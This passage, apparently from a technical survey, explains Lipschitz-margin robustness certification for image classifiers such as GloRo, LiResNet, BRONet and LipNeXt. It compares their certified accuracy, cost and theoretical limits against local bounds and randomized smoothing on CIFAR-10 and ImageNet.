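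With the target set to ε/2, a GloRo network also has a global guarantee that two inputs at most ε apart never receive different certified answers. Their midpoint is within ε/2 of both, so both certified answers must match the midpoint's answer.

Training against only the strongest rival becomes inefficient when there are many classes. In *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet*, Hu, Zou and colleagues (2023) found that the strongest rival changed from one pass through the data to the next for more than 30% of Tiny-ImageNet images early in training, compared with about 10% for CIFAR-10. Their EMMA loss therefore raises the score of every rival that is behind the correct class. It adds ε K_ji if the correct class's lead over that rival already certifies distance ε, and otherwise adds just enough to tie the two scores.

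### Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10

The table shows certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at distance 36/255. This distance allows a change of 36 levels in one colour value, or about 0.65 levels in each of the 3,072 values. The first two rows come from Leino and colleagues, and the others from *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026). "Generated data" means extra training images from a diffusion model, a type of image generator.

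| Method | Parameters | Generated data | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz-margin training, 2018 | not stated | no | 63.1% | 38.1% |
| GloRo, 2021 | about 2 million | no | 77.0% | 58.4% |
| Cayley layers, 2021 | 21 million | no | 74.6% | 61.4% |
| SLL, 2023 | 236 million | no | 73.3% | 64.8% |
| LiResNet, 2023 | 83 million | no | 81.0% | 69.8% |
| BRONet, 2025 | 68 million | no | 81.6% | 70.6% |
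| LipNeXt, 2026 | 64 million | no | 81.5% | 71.2% |
| LipNeXt, 2026 | 256 million | no | 85.0% | 73.2% |
| BRONet, 2025 | 68 million | yes | 87.2% | 78.3% |
| LipNeXt, 2026 | 256 million | yes | 88.2% | 79.2% |
| LipNeXt, 2026 | 512 million | yes | 92.7% | 81.7% |

LiResNet's improvement came partly from a better bound. The usual bound for a residual block is 1 + c, where c is the Lipschitz constant of the branch. LiResNet uses blocks of the form x + Wx and places the activation after the addition. The block is then a single linear map, I + W, and a program can compute its norm directly. If W = −I/2, the norm is 1/2, but the usual rule gives 3/2. In Hu, Zou and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-100, the tighter bound let LiResNet benefit from extra depth, while three earlier designs did not improve with depth. LiResNet also used the EMMA loss, so the bound does not account for all of the improvement.

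Since then, data and size have mattered more than the method of controlling the norms. Generated data raised BRONet's certified accuracy by 7.7 percentage points without adding parameters. LipNeXt is only 0.6 points ahead of BRONet at about 65 million parameters and without generated data. Quadrupling LipNeXt's size added 2.0 points at 36/255 but lowered certified accuracy at 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%. Hu and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting on a small dataset.

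The clearest comparison covers seven ways of controlling the layer norms, all using generated data and networks with 59 to 83 million parameters. Certified accuracy ranges from 76.4% to 78.3%, and a method that regularizes the norms without fixing them reaches 78.1%. Cayley layers, which make each matrix orthogonal, reach 77.7% in this comparison, up from 61.4% in 2021. Only 0.6 points separate them from BRONet's layers, so most of the progress since 2021 must have come from architecture, training and data.

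According to *Lipschitz Thinking*, Prach and Lampert found that each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5% to certified accuracy, so each further gain of that size requires twice as much data as the last.

### Certified accuracy on ImageNet

LiResNet was the first network to obtain deterministic certificates on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. The next table compares it with its successors. Training times are for a machine with eight H100 processors. The LiResNet and LipNeXt results come from separate networks trained for each of the two distances.

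| Network | Parameters | Generated data | Minutes per epoch | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | no | 5.3 | 35.0% | 14.2% |
| LiResNet++ | 83 million | yes | not stated | 38.3% | not stated |
| BRONet | 86 million | no | 10.5 | 37.6% | not stated |
| BRONet | 86 million | yes | not stated | 40.7% | not stated |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | no | 8.9 | 40.3% | 21.1% |
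| LipNeXt | 2 billion | no | 17.8 | 41.2% | 22.4% |

At 36/255, the 2-billion-parameter LipNeXt is 3.6 points ahead of BRONet trained without generated data but only 0.5 points ahead of BRONet trained with it, despite having more than 20 times as many parameters. No one seems to have reported ImageNet results for LipNeXt trained with generated data.

LipNeXt's main contribution is probably making large certified networks practical to train. Its training step moves each weight matrix directly from one orthogonal matrix to another, and the network mixes neighbouring pixels by shifting some channels sideways instead of using convolutions. Orthogonal matrices and shifts both preserve length, so the product stays at 1 apart from rounding. The version with 1 billion parameters takes less time per epoch than BRONet with 86 million.

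Widening LipNeXt raised its certified accuracy more than deepening it did. On 400 ImageNet classes, for perturbations up to distance 1, widening a 32-layer network from 1,024 to 4,096 channels raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%. At a width of 2,048 channels, going from 32 to 128 layers raised it only from 26.2% to 26.8%.

The same distance also allows a smaller change to every colour value when the image is larger. On a 224 × 224 colour image, a distance of 36/255 allows every colour value to change by 0.09 levels. A distance of 1 allows about 0.66 levels, similar to what 36/255 allows on CIFAR-10.

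### Cost compared with other certificates

After training, a program computes the layer norms once and can then certify each input from the scores it has already computed. Other certificates need more computation for every input. Leino and colleagues measured the difference on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images.

| Method | Time to certify the test set | Memory per image | Certified accuracy at 36/255 |
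|---|---|---|---|
| GloRo | 0.4 s | 1.8 MB | 58.4% |
| BCP | 5.8 s | 19.1 MB | 51.3% |
| KW | 2,516 s | 1,438 MB | 50.9% |
| Randomized smoothing | 36,846 s | 19.8 MB | 64.2% |

BCP, by Lee, Lee and Park, uses local Lipschitz bounds. KW, by Wong and Kolter, computes a convex set that contains every output a region of inputs could produce. GloRo takes about 0.04 milliseconds per image, and KW takes about 250 milliseconds. More precise local methods, such as Shi and colleagues', can take minutes per image.

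GloRo also needs less memory and time for training than BCP or KW, but it takes longer than ordinary training. It ran for 800 epochs at 6.9 seconds each, about an hour and a half, while ordinary training stopped after about three and a half minutes.

Randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ, and p_A and p_B are the probabilities of the two most common answers, the certified distance is

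(σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, this is 0.64. This too is a Lipschitz certificate, because each Φ⁻¹(p) changes by at most 1/σ per unit change in the input. The constant comes from the noise, so the method works with any classifier, however large its layer product.

However, the program can only estimate the probabilities, which takes thousands to 100,000 runs of the network per image. The usual setup also leaves about a 0.1% chance of a false certificate. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports nearly ten times faster certification using a locally linearized model of the network. Even at that speed, smoothing would take thousands of times as long as GloRo in the comparison above.

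Smoothing still leads at long distances on ImageNet. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports a certified accuracy of 32.7% at distance 1.5 for its hybrid method and 30.6% for the best earlier method it tested. LipNeXt reaches only 22.4%, even at the shorter distance of 1. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) names smoothing and Lipschitz networks as the two leading approaches for Euclidean changes. Smoothing suits applications that can wait seconds and tolerate a small risk of error, while the layer product suits those that need an immediate, deterministic guarantee.

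### Does a global bound waste capacity?

A certificate for one image requires only a local bound, but training with a global bound penalizes steepness even far from any real image. This may use up capacity the network needs for classification. In the GloRo network for CIFAR-10, the global bound was 15.8, while a search near the test images found local slopes averaging 3.7.

Leino and colleagues prove in reply that if local bounds can certify a finite set of points at distance ε, then some other function classifies those points identically and can certify them all at ε using its global Lipschitz constant. Certified points from different classes must be more than 2ε apart, since otherwise their midpoint would have to belong to both classes. The new function gives every input the class of its nearest point in the set and scores the input by its distance to the boundary between classes, divided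 by ε. This function has Lipschitz constant at most 1/ε, and every point in the set is more than ε from the boundary.

A one-dimensional example has a point of one class at 0, a point of the other at 1, and ε = 0.4. The score (0.5 − x)/0.4 has a slope of magnitude 2.5 everywhere and equals 1.25 at 0 and −1.25 at 1. Dividing 1.25 by 2.5 gives a certified distance of 0.5, which is more than the required 0.4.

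The theorem shows that a global bound need not prevent certification of the training data, but it does not answer most of the objection. The function it uses is a nearest-neighbour classifier, which generalizes poorly on photographs. The theorem also does not show that a network of reasonable size can represent this function with a layer product near 1/ε, or that training would find it.

The experimental evidence is more favourable to global bounds. GloRo certified 7 percentage points more of the CIFAR-10 test images than BCP, which trains with local bounds. Part of that lead came from MinMax, a sorting activation, but GloRo still matched or beat BCP when it used ReLU. The GloRo network's certified accuracy was 58.4% and its accuracy under an attack was 69.2%, so a perfect local certificate could add at most 10.8 points.

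The loss of ordinary accuracy is a stronger sign of wasted capacity. The 2-billion-parameter LipNeXt classifies 57.0% of ImageNet images correctly when trained for distance 36/255, and 41.0% when trained for distance 1. The hybrid smoothing method has a reported accuracy of 72.3%. But the largest LipNeXt reaches 92.7% on CIFAR-10, so more parameters and data can recover much of the loss on an easier task.

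A program can also combine the two approaches. Leino and colleagues suggest checking every input with the global bound and running a slower local method only on the inputs that fail.
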